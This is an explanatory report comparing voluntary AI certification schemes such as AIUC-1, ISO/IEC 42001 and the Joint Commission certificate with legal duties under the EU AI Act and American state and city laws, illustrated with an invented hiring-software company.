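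AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes a hypothetical agent that might pay an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool. The evidence includes the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, any limits on its transactions, and its records of each tool call. A firm can also choose to require human approval for sensitive actions. A tester then tries to provoke unauthorised actions, obtain restricted data and push the agent into decisions beyond its remit. The report records the pass criteria, faults, repairs and retest results. The financial institution that uses the agent decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

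ISO/IEC 42001 requires a firm to define its tests, and the auditor reviews the firm's records of them. Under AIUC-1, someone other than the vendor tries to make the AI agent fail. This gives a buyer direct evidence about it, at least for the attacks tried.

It is harder to say how demanding the tests are. Mindgard reports more than 5,000 scenarios, while Intercom mentions more than a thousand in its announcement. Mindgard says its count includes many variations on the same kind of attack. A buyer learns more by checking whether the scenarios fit the agent, since a voice assistant and an agent that writes and runs code can fail in very different ways.

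A certificate under AIUC's standard lasts 12 months, but the agent must go through technical tests at least every three months to keep it. These tests are more frequent than the annual surveillance audits for ISO/IEC 42001. A vendor could still replace the model behind its agent the day after a test, up to three months before the next scheduled one. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, so two current certificates may refer to different versions.

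The vendor receives the certificate, a badge for its website and a full report with the test results, which need not be published. Intercom's announcement describes the testing at some length but gives no results. Since June 2026, certified firms have been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit that also contributes to the standard. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), an entry for a company that sells AI sales coaching, gives the version of the standard and a date in July 2025, but no test results and no date for the latest quarterly test. Fin advises buyers to ask for the report as well as the badge. Zeltser would also ask for evidence from the most recent retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

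Before vendors receive a certificate, they fix the weaknesses that testers find, so a certified agent may have done poorly at first. That is fine if the repairs work, and the report should show the retests. The consequences of failing a test after certification are less clear. According to Mindgard, a failed quarterly test puts the certificate at risk, but AIUC has not published a repair procedure or a grace period. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 are more specific about suspension and withdrawal.

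**Who checks AIUC.** AIUC helps vendors fill gaps, then tests their agents and issues the certificates, jobs that the ISO system keeps apart. Schellman, an auditor, says it acts only as an assessor and gives no advice. That protects Schellman's part of the audit but does not separate AIUC's roles. AIUC also accredits the auditors, with no outside accreditation body involved. Zeltser notes that vendors choose their auditor and, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", decide which agent to submit.

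AIUC also sells insurance for certified agents. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to obtain such a policy. The policy covers the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy.

AIUC presents this connection as a strength. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test cars. According to the article, insurers also helped create safety testing for cars and electrical appliances. The founders argue that AIUC has a reason to test strictly because it will lose money on claims if it certifies a dangerous agent. Zeltser instead draws a comparison with credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

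Mindgard's account of the insurance weakens the founders' argument. AIUC designs the policies, prices the risk and earns commission, but it is not a licensed insurer, and a partner insurer pays the claims. Part of the commission may depend on the size of the losses, so AIUC has something to lose, but less than a company that pays claims from its own funds. The incentive also depends on someone making a claim. An agent's owner will notice the loss if the agent wrongly pays out thousands of refunds, but if it rejects an applicant who never learns why, there may be no claim.

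This matters because Fin lists agents that score candidates or conduct interviews among the systems that AIUC-1 can cover. The technical tests Fin describes check for invented answers, successful attacks and unsafe use of tools, but none compares the rates at which men and women advance. If Alder built an interviewing agent, the agent could withstand every attack and still favour men. An employer would need to check the report for a separate bias test and ask for one if there was none.

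### A consumer label and a hospital certificate

AIUC-1 is aimed mainly at corporate buyers, who can ask for a long report, while the Digital Trust Label, from the non-profit Swiss Digital Initiative, is meant for ordinary users of a digital service. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, a 2023 paper by Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, used an adapted version of the label to study whether labels affect trust, and described how the original worked at the time. Independent auditors checked a service against 35 criteria: 12 on security, 8 on data protection, 9 on reliability and 6 on fair user interaction. The service had to meet all of them to receive the label. This requirement appears stricter than that of ISO/IEC 42001, under which a firm can be certified with minor faults still to fix.

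The criteria concern the digital service as a whole, and AI may be only one part of it. Some are concrete, such as encrypting data in transit. Reliability includes keeping the service running, which is different from giving correct answers. One person interviewed by Scharowski and colleagues noticed this gap and suggested an accuracy criterion that would require the AI to be right 99% of the time rather than 80%. Another criterion requires equal treatment of all users. For hiring software, the effect of this criterion would depend largely on whether "users" meant the employers who buy it or the applicants it ranks.

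Other schemes cover a single sector. Brogle and colleagues piloted context-specific certification in finance in 2025. Since 2026, American hospitals have been able to apply for an AI certificate from the Joint Commission, a non-profit best known for accrediting hospitals. In health care, accreditation usually means approval of a hospital or clinic, not of a certification body.

The scheme grew out of the Joint Commission's partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health-care providers and technology companies. They issued joint guidance in September 2025. CHAI then published playbooks on topics such as oversight committees, impact assessments and managing suppliers, and the Joint Commission launched the certificate days later. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes the playbooks and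 the certificate as closely aligned. A hospital can use the playbooks to prepare, and the Joint Commission decides whether to certify it.

Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists the five areas the assessment covers: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring safety and performance, and transparency and training. A hospital does not need Joint Commission accreditation to apply. The scheme assesses whether the hospital has sound arrangements for deciding which uses of AI are appropriate. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman stresses that the scheme does not make those decisions itself or certify individual AI products.

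Joint Commission (2025) warns that even a tool approved by the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, can disrupt established ways of working and lead to errors. A test of the tool alone might not reveal this, so there is good reason to examine the hospital too. The scheme's weakness is that it gives hospitals a lot of freedom in how they comply. Grubbs, a Joint Commission representative, told Healthcare Dive that the scheme sets out principles and lets organisations "determine what that looks like", partly so that small and rural hospitals can take part. Two certified hospitals may therefore differ greatly in how carefully they monitor the same diagnostic tool.

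Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. The network tells patients they can ask their care team to explain how AI may support their care. This gives patients someone to question, which the other schemes seldom do for people affected by AI, although the care team's explanation is not the same as access to the reviewers' findings. Hughes (2026) reports in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification* that the network had been developing its AI governance for years, so the certificate may confirm existing practice more than it shows a change.

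*ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a second health-care scheme, which the American College of Radiology announced in December 2026. The scheme will examine how radiology facilities choose, use and monitor AI, beginning with ten pilot sites in 2027. It too assesses the facility that uses the AI.

### The schemes compared

A firm can test a product without being answerable for the results. Alder could run AI Verify, find the ratio of 0.7 and tell nobody. ISO/IEC 42001 involves no outside test of the software, but an applicant can complain to the certification body. AIUC-1 combines outside testing with a certificate that the vendor can lose, but a person harmed by the agent has no right under the scheme to see the report.

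The table applies the four accountability questions to each scheme. It leaves out rights that come from laws or contracts.

| Scheme | Does an outsider test the AI? | Who may ask the firm to explain itself? | What must the firm show? | Who judges the answer? | What follows if it is bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | No | Nobody | Nothing | The firm | Nothing |
| AI Verify toolkit | No, the firm runs the tests | Nobody | Nothing, though it can share the report | The firm | Nothing |
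| Singapore's assurance pilot | Yes, a specialist tester | The tester, by agreement | The application in its real setting | The tester and the firm | The firm decides what to fix |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | An assessor examines the product, largely through the developer's evidence | The assessor | Evidence on transparency, accountability, bias and privacy | Assessors and certifiers under the IEEE's scheme | No mark |
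| AIUC-1 | Yes, AIUC, at least every three months | AIUC and the auditor | The agent itself, and evidence of its controls | The auditor reports and AIUC issues the certificate | Repairs before certification; later, possible loss of the certificate |
| Digital Trust Label (2023) | An auditor checks the service, but not how accurate its AI is | The auditor | Evidence on all 35 criteria | The auditor | No label |
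| Joint Commission certificate | No | The Joint Commission | Its governance and practice in five areas | The Joint Commission | No certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | The certification body, which must also look into outsiders' complaints | Its management system and a sample of its records | The certification body | Correction, suspension or withdrawal |

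## How does voluntary certification differ from complying with the law?

A company that loses its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can keep selling its software. If the software breaks the law, an authority may be able to fine the company and order the product off the market, even if the company is certified. A company can use the same documents for certification and legal compliance, but achieving one does not establish the other.

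The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, classifies software for ranking job applicants as high-risk. Most of the Act's duties for such systems fall on providers, the firms that develop and sell them.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AI Act duties for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | A contract between the firm and its certification body | A regulation that binds every provider on the EU market |
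| Who may enforce it | The certification body | National authorities, or the European Commission's AI Office for some systems |
| Who chooses the scope | The firm, subject to the auditor's checks | Legislators, who list the uses and products covered |
| What the firm discloses | Basic facts about the certificate, and the audit report if the firm agrees | An entry in an EU database, instructions for customers, and technical documents for the authorities |
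| What a breach costs | Correction, suspension or loss of the certificate | Correction, withdrawal of the product, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

For large firms, the higher of the two fine limits applies. A firm can leave a certification scheme when it becomes inconvenient, but it can avoid the Act's duties only by leaving the EU market or changing what it sells. Alder, the invented company whose software advances women at 0.7 times the rate of men, could certify only one product line, but the Act would cover all its high-risk products.

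Even under the Act, a provider can avoid most of the duties for a system on the high-risk list if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk. It must document this assessment, register the system, and show the assessment to any authority that requests it. Alder could not use this exception because its system profiles people, and the Act always treats listed systems that do so as high-risk.

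The Act also gives outsiders rights that certification does not. A rejected applicant who has no contract with Alder or the employer can still complain to a public authority, and can ask the employer to explain what part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affected them.

### Listed duties and self-chosen risks

Colorado's new law on automated decisions, due to take effect in January 2027, is an example of a legal checklist. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes what an employer must do when software materially influences a decision to reject an applicant. Within 30 days, the employer must explain the decision and the software's role in it, and tell the applicant how to exercise their rights. A reviewer can check each of these items. If an employer rejects 1,000 applicants in this way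 and sends 900 notices, it has failed to comply 100 times, however well it manages its other risks.

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit instead starts from the risks the firm itself has identified, so it can catch problems that no legislator foresaw. For example, Alder might discover that its software marks down people who took time off work for illness, even if no law mentions gaps in a CV. But Alder also decides how much of that risk to accept, just as it decided that any ratio above 0.65 was good enough.

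Voluntary certification and legal compliance differ less than they seem to, because many legal duties also require firms to find and treat their own risks. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Making digital regulation work* (2025), a study of technical standards under the Act, describes the high-risk requirements as deliberately abstract and hard for firms to implement. For example, the Act requires Alder to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against it, but sets no minimum ratio.

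The standard contains some yes-or-no duties. When Birch, the other invented company, skipped its impact assessments, the auditors could tell without weighing any risks.

Certification and legal compliance differ more reliably in who makes the final decision about acceptable risk. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit that an auditor could substitute for Alder's 0.65. A public authority enforcing the AI Act can reject Alder's judgement and order it to change the product, and if Alder disagrees, a court can decide.

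### How the AI Act uses standards

Under the EU's New Approach, which dates from 1985, product laws set only essential requirements and European standards supply the technical detail, as the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, explains. A firm does not have to follow the standards if it can show in some other way that it meets the law.

For the AI Act, the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards in ten areas. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, these include risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity and quality management. The organisations' joint committee, with members from industry, academia and civil society, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend meetings but do not write the texts.

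A standard published by CEN and CENELEC gains special legal effect under the Act only once the Commission has checked that it accurately reflects the law and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. An annex shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements. After the citation, a firm that follows the standard benefits from the presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the firm meets those requirements until they show otherwise.

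If the Commission cites a standard on the quality of training data and Alder follows it, an authority that suspects a breach of the Act's data rules has to prove the breach. If Alder uses its own method instead, it has to persuade the authority that the method satisfies the Act's general wording. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so following the data standard would not help Alder in a cybersecurity investigation.

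A firm does not need a certificate to benefit from the presumption of conformity, which comes from following the standard. For hiring software, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, notes that among the uses on the Act's high-risk list, outside assessment currently concerns only biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Outside assessors also help assess some products that contain AI, including certain medical devices.

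Alder could therefore complete the legal assessment without any outsider examining its software or records, whereas a voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would require an independent audit. A buyer comparing the two must weigh an outside check backed by a weak penalty against a self-assessment backed by large fines if it is wrong. Neither route requires an outsider to test Alder's ranking model before it goes on sale.

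### EN 18286, and why ISO/IEC 42001 cannot replace it

Quality management was the first of the ten areas to have a published standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as requirements and guidance for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system in organisations that provide AI systems. The standard applies to every sector and covers governance, documentation and control of an AI system throughout its life.

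The standard is built around Article 17 of the AI Act. Under that article, a provider of high-risk AI needs written policies and procedures for:

- complying with the Act, including when it changes a system
- designing, developing and testing systems
- managing data and risks
- monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents
- communicating with authorities and keeping records
- providing resources and assigning responsibility to managers and staff

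A standard's publication is easy to confuse with its citation by the Commission, but only citation gives firms a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. On 23 July, BSI told British customers in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) that the standard provided this presumption, although the Commission had not yet cited it. The citation took effect on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's online tracker entry *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A firm that adopted EN 18286 in July could prepare early, but it could not yet rely on the presumption.

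ISO/IEC 42001 cannot serve the same purpose, although European countries have adopted it too. According to the Commission's FAQ, the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. The standard is meant to help an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while Article 17 is meant to ensure that a provider's high-risk systems comply with the Act.

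Under the Act, Alder needs a quality management system for every high-risk product, not just the ones it chooses to include, and it cannot drop a duty because its own risk assessment found no need for it. Under ISO/IEC 42001, Alder must work out what to report and to whom, whereas Article 17 of the Act requires a procedure for reporting serious incidents.

A firm certified under ISO/IEC 42001 could reuse its assigned roles, internal audits, document control and test records in a system under EN 18286. It would still have to compare the two standards clause by clause and fill the gaps. The certificate is therefore probably useful preparation for complying with the AI Act, but it does not prove compliance.

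EN 18286 covers how a provider runs its organisation, and CEN-CENELEC calls it one of the first building blocks in a larger set. So Alder could follow it completely and still breach the Act's separate rules on data or accuracy. An authority could then act against the product, and Alder's quality system would not be a defence.

### How late standards helped postpone the law

The high-risk duties for hiring software were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them by amending the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It delayed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses on the Act's high-risk list, which include hiring, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products.

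Late standards were one of the official reasons for postponing the original date. The Omnibus's introductory text states that delays in preparing the standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the date risked significantly increasing costs. It also cites delays in guidance and in setting up national authorities, so the standards bodies were not solely responsible.

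The Commission originally proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. The final text sets fixed dates instead, so further delays in drafting the standards will not automatically postpone the duties. Legislators could amend the dates again.

Commission officials attributed the slow drafting largely to a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms to speed up standard-making across the economy, EUbusiness reports in *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman also called for more openness about the drafting.

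The postponement shows that voluntary standards can have a large effect on compulsory rules. The Act did not make the high-risk duties conditional on finished standards, and a firm could have complied without them. But legislators accepted that firms would struggle on their own to turn the Act's general wording into engineering work. As a result, applicants have to wait longer for the protections.

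If Alder lawfully puts its software on the EU market before December 2027, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties. If it significantly changes the design after that date, all the duties would apply to that product. Alder therefore has a reason to launch early and to argue that later updates are minor.

### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

Some American legislators have instead tried linking law to voluntary standards through safe harbours, which give a firm a defence or lighter treatment if it followed a named standard or framework. Unlike a European harmonised standard, that standard or framework need not have been written for the law in question.

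Texas has had such a provision in force since January 2026. It is in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's code that prohibits certain uses of AI, including developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the chapter, and only after giving the firm 60 days to fix the violation. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the firm could have fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, with daily penalties if the violation continues.

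The statute's safe harbour protects a firm that discovers its own violation through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. The condition of substantial compliance with NIST's generative AI profile, or another recognised risk management framework, applies only to the internal review. Summaries often make the safe harbour sound broader than it is. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, for example, presents such compliance as a defence in its own right.

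If Alder's quarterly tests revealed a violation, Alder could invoke the testing defence without following any framework. If its lawyers instead found the violation while reviewing old emails, Alder would need to show that it substantially complied with the NIST profile or another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify, though the statute does not name it. A certificate could help as evidence, but the law does not require one. A firm that follows NIST's advice but never discovers its violation cannot use this defence.

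The ratio of 0.7 might never reach that stage. Under the Texas chapter, a difference in outcomes between groups is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate. The attorney general would need more evidence, perhaps from Alder's files. After receiving a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand the measures that a firm uses to evaluate its system, the system's known limitations and other relevant documents.

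The Texas defence refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so its conditions change whenever NIST revises the profile, without a vote in the Texas legislature. A firm that relies on the defence has to follow the revisions, because a defence based on an old edition may fail.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act included a safe harbour that never came into operation. It would have given a firm a defence if the firm discovered and cured a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework. The Act also required employers and other users of high-risk AI to take the NIST and ISO/IEC documents into account when designing their risk management programmes.

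Industry objected to the Act as a whole, and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block it. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement. The state scrapped the original before it could take effect on 30 June, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law is due to apply from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it.

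The repeal removed the duty of care, the annual impact assessments and the old defence. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of enforcement under the new law mentions a 60-day chance to cure violations, available until 2030, but no defence for following NIST or ISO documents. Companies that sought an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate mainly for legal protection in Colorado did not get that protection.

The replacement may be more useful to an applicant in some respects. The developer must tell employers about the system's known limitations, which would probably include Alder's ratio of 0.7. A rejected applicant can ask to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision, where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and may not simply defer to the software. However, only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties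 of up to $20,000 per violation. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the American privacy group EPIC criticises the law for giving people no right to sue violators.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois has made outside audits a legal requirement for some AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) applies to the largest developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must undergo the audits, and the first are due from January 2028.

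Each developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Once a year, an independent auditor examines the developer's compliance and internal controls, describes any departures and recommends improvements.

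Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Levi and colleagues write that it covers all of the developer's obligations under the Act. DLA Piper (2026), which quotes the statute, writes that it covers only the section on frontier AI frameworks, and Wilson Sonsini describes it similarly. On the narrower reading, the auditor would not have to check whether the developer reported safety incidents within the Act's 72-hour limit.

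The Illinois scheme has much in common with voluntary certification. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor cannot have any other financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer also sets its own danger thresholds, much as Alder set its own limit for bias. An audit can therefore confirm that a developer followed its framework without showing that the framework is strict enough.

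Unlike Alder, an Illinois developer must publish its approach on its website, where critics can compare it with competitors' approaches. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, it must publish a redacted copy and a summary, and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The auditor must have access to unredacted material. A developer that skips the audit or fails to publish the report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

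The Illinois law gives private individuals no right to sue and does not address ranking software like Alder's. It also has no results to study yet. But New York City has required audits of hiring tools since 2023, long enough for researchers and government auditors to examine how employers responded.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 applies to employers in New York City that use automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. The audit must be less than a year old. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and they can accrue daily.

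An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can leave the 0.7 hidden, but the law would require an employer using Alder's software to publish it, under the name "impact ratio". The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could keep using the software unless another law, such as one against discrimination, prohibited it.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) examined how employers had responded. For the study, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

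These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools. Others may have decided that the law did not cover their tools, because a recruiter made the final choice and the software's score carried too little weight in the decision. An outsider could not distinguish these employers from ones that ignored the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance," in which the absence of a report neither proves nor rules out a violation.

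Almost all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may have had little bias, but employers with worse results may also have stopped using a tool, decided that the law did not cover it, or not published the audit. The published ratios are therefore poor evidence about hiring software in general. Although the scheme was compulsory, employers still had discretion over its scope, which is usually a weakness of voluntary certification.

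In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about automated hiring tools. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place. Some people who tried to complain may therefore never have reached the department.

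The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. When the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies, they identified at least 17 potential cases. These were not proven violations, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline judgements.

Complaints were likely to be a weak source of information about violations of this law, because an applicant who receives no notice may not know that software scored them. A certification body has to audit each ISO/IEC 42001 client every year, whether or not anyone complains. The city could impose penalties, but it had no comparable routine for finding employers that broke the law.

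## Who writes AI standards, and what can they agree to require?

ISO/IEC 42001 contains no limit that would have stopped Alder from accepting a ratio of 0.7, partly because people from competing companies and many countries have to agree on every sentence of such a standard.

### How a draft becomes a standard

ISO and the IEC share a committee for AI, SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. They nominate experts to working groups, which write the text by consensus. Consensus here means that no important party maintains a serious objection, so it does not require unanimity. The head of each group judges when it has reached consensus. The national bodies then comment on drafts and vote. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

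The European committee, JTC 21, dates from 2021. It has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). After the European Commission requests a harmonised standard, experts in working groups prepare a draft. They choose its verbs carefully because "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation, as Bisconti and Galisai explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026). Interested parties can comment during a public enquiry, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote. The Commission estimates that a European standard takes six years on average, EUbusiness reports.

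Each national body decides how to vote by consulting a "mirror committee" of its own members, who usually pay a fee to belong. In the working groups, experts speak for themselves and their employers. They typically cover their own travel and hotel costs, which is harder for a small charity than for a large company.

European drafters often start from international texts. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001, and an expert on both committees said that big technology companies pushed for it to serve as the AI Act's quality management standard. The dispute delayed work on that standard by more than a year and ended with an agreement to go through the international text line by line, keeping what fitted European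 law.

### Who takes part

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's names or employers. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore compiled its own list. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 and added others whom posts or conference biographies described as members. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total.

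The group also examined the membership lists that some national bodies publish.

| Committee | People counted | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| French mirror committee | Not given | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| British mirror committee | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
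| Dutch mirror committee | 52 | 30 people | Not given | Fewer groups than Philips has branches on the committee |

The count of 143 JTC 21 members covered at most about 70% of the committee, since the Commission put the membership at more than 200 at the time. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to list themselves. But consultants sell their expertise, so they may advertise committee work more readily than civil servants do.

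The European Commission's statements about who takes part are hard to reconcile. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still supplied most of the participants, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it cited a survey that JTC 21 had launched in March 2025, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are behind a login, and the Commission gave no response rate and did not say whether "independents" included self-employed consultants. Membership may also have changed between the two counts. Neither count is conclusive, but the national lists are firmer evidence, and they cover the committees that decide how countries vote.

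A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Companies with offices in several countries can join several delegations. One expert recalled that people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions turned out to have the same line manager. These accounts are anonymous, but a former representative of the consumer organisation BEUC described similar behaviour under her own name.

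Companies can want different things from a standard. A small European supplier may want clear instructions for meeting the law, while a multinational may prefer rules close to those it already follows elsewhere. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair at the time, said that many participants favoured best practice over enforceable requirements. Industry's majority is therefore not a single bloc, but it does mean that people who will have to pay for compliance help decide what it involves.

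### Why test criteria are hard to agree on

Even a committee without commercial interests would struggle to set a pass mark for AI. A conventional product standard can describe a test that any competent laboratory can repeat with the same result, but many AI models give different outputs when run twice on the same input. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards should instead require measured properties, such as an error rate, to stay within stated limits when testers vary the conditions. The committee would still have to decide which conditions to vary and how much variation to allow.

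Test methods are also immature. A model can score well on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and do much worse when the data change slightly. Bias depends on the setting, so testers need realistic scenarios as well as a single score. Tests must be precise enough for independent laboratories to get consistent results, but general enough to stay useful as models change.

Even with an agreed test, the right pass mark would depend on the use. Bisconti and Galisai point out that an error rate acceptable in filtering online posts could be unacceptable in medicine. They propose general standards that specify methods and evidence, and separate documents that set the thresholds for each sector. A hiring document could contain the limit on selection ratios that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks, but somebody would still have to choose that limit.

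### Two measures of fair ranking

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a licence. Fifty of the men and 30 of the women hold one, and everyone with a licence is suitable. A perfect ranking tool would advance only those 80 people.

A hiring tool can pass one measure of fairness and fail another. For example, 100 men and 100 women might apply for a job that requires a licence, which 50 of the men and 30 of the women hold. A perfect tool would advance exactly those 80 people. It would pass a common measure that compares error rates, because it makes no errors about either group. It would fail the four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates, because the women's rate is 0.6 of the men's and the threshold is 0.8. The employer could equalise the rates by advancing 40 men and 40 women, but the tool would then reject ten licensed men and advance ten women without a licence.

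Better software cannot remove the conflict. Let *t* be the share of suitable applicants whom a tool advances, and *f* the share of unsuitable ones. If its error rates are equal, *t* and *f* are the same for both sexes. The selection rates are then:

- men: 0.5*t* + 0.5*f*
- women: 0.3*t* + 0.7*f*

The difference is 0.2(*t* − *f*), which is zero only if *t* equals *f*. In that case the tool would advance unsuitable people as often as suitable ones, so it would be useless for hiring. Whenever the share of suitable applicants differs between two groups, no useful tool can equalise both the error rates and the selection rates.

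Choosing between the measures requires a judgement about the job and its history. If the licence is necessary for the job, equal error rates seem a reasonable aim. But if "suitable" means "similar to the people this employer hired before", a tool with equal error rates could reproduce an old preference for men. Comparing selection rates would at least reveal the gap between men and women.

A committee writing for every sector and many legal systems will find it hard to agree on one measure. It can more easily require each firm to choose a measure, give its reasons and record the results. ISO/IEC 42001 takes that approach to testing, so Alder set its own limit of 0.65. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every prescribed step against bias and the harm could remain.

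### Are private bodies settling questions of rights?

Harmonised standards used to deal mainly with health and safety, such as how easily a toy catches fire. Under the AI Act they also support rules that protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, that much of its real rule-making would take place in standards bodies. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a conference paper, accepts that governments can delegate work to experts, as they do with central banks, but criticises AI standard-setting for combining this with corporate dominance, little public oversight and high costs for anyone who wants to join.

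Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, also writing about the AI Act, warned that a standards body may avoid a hard moral question by recording only what its members already agree on, which leaves developers to answer it. The fairness example fits this account better than the idea of a committee imposing its values, since Alder ends up making the decision. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed standards that require minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, so that people closer to each use of an AI system could judge the results. Such a standard could make Alder publish both its selection rates and its error rates, and employers, unions and applicants could argue about them.

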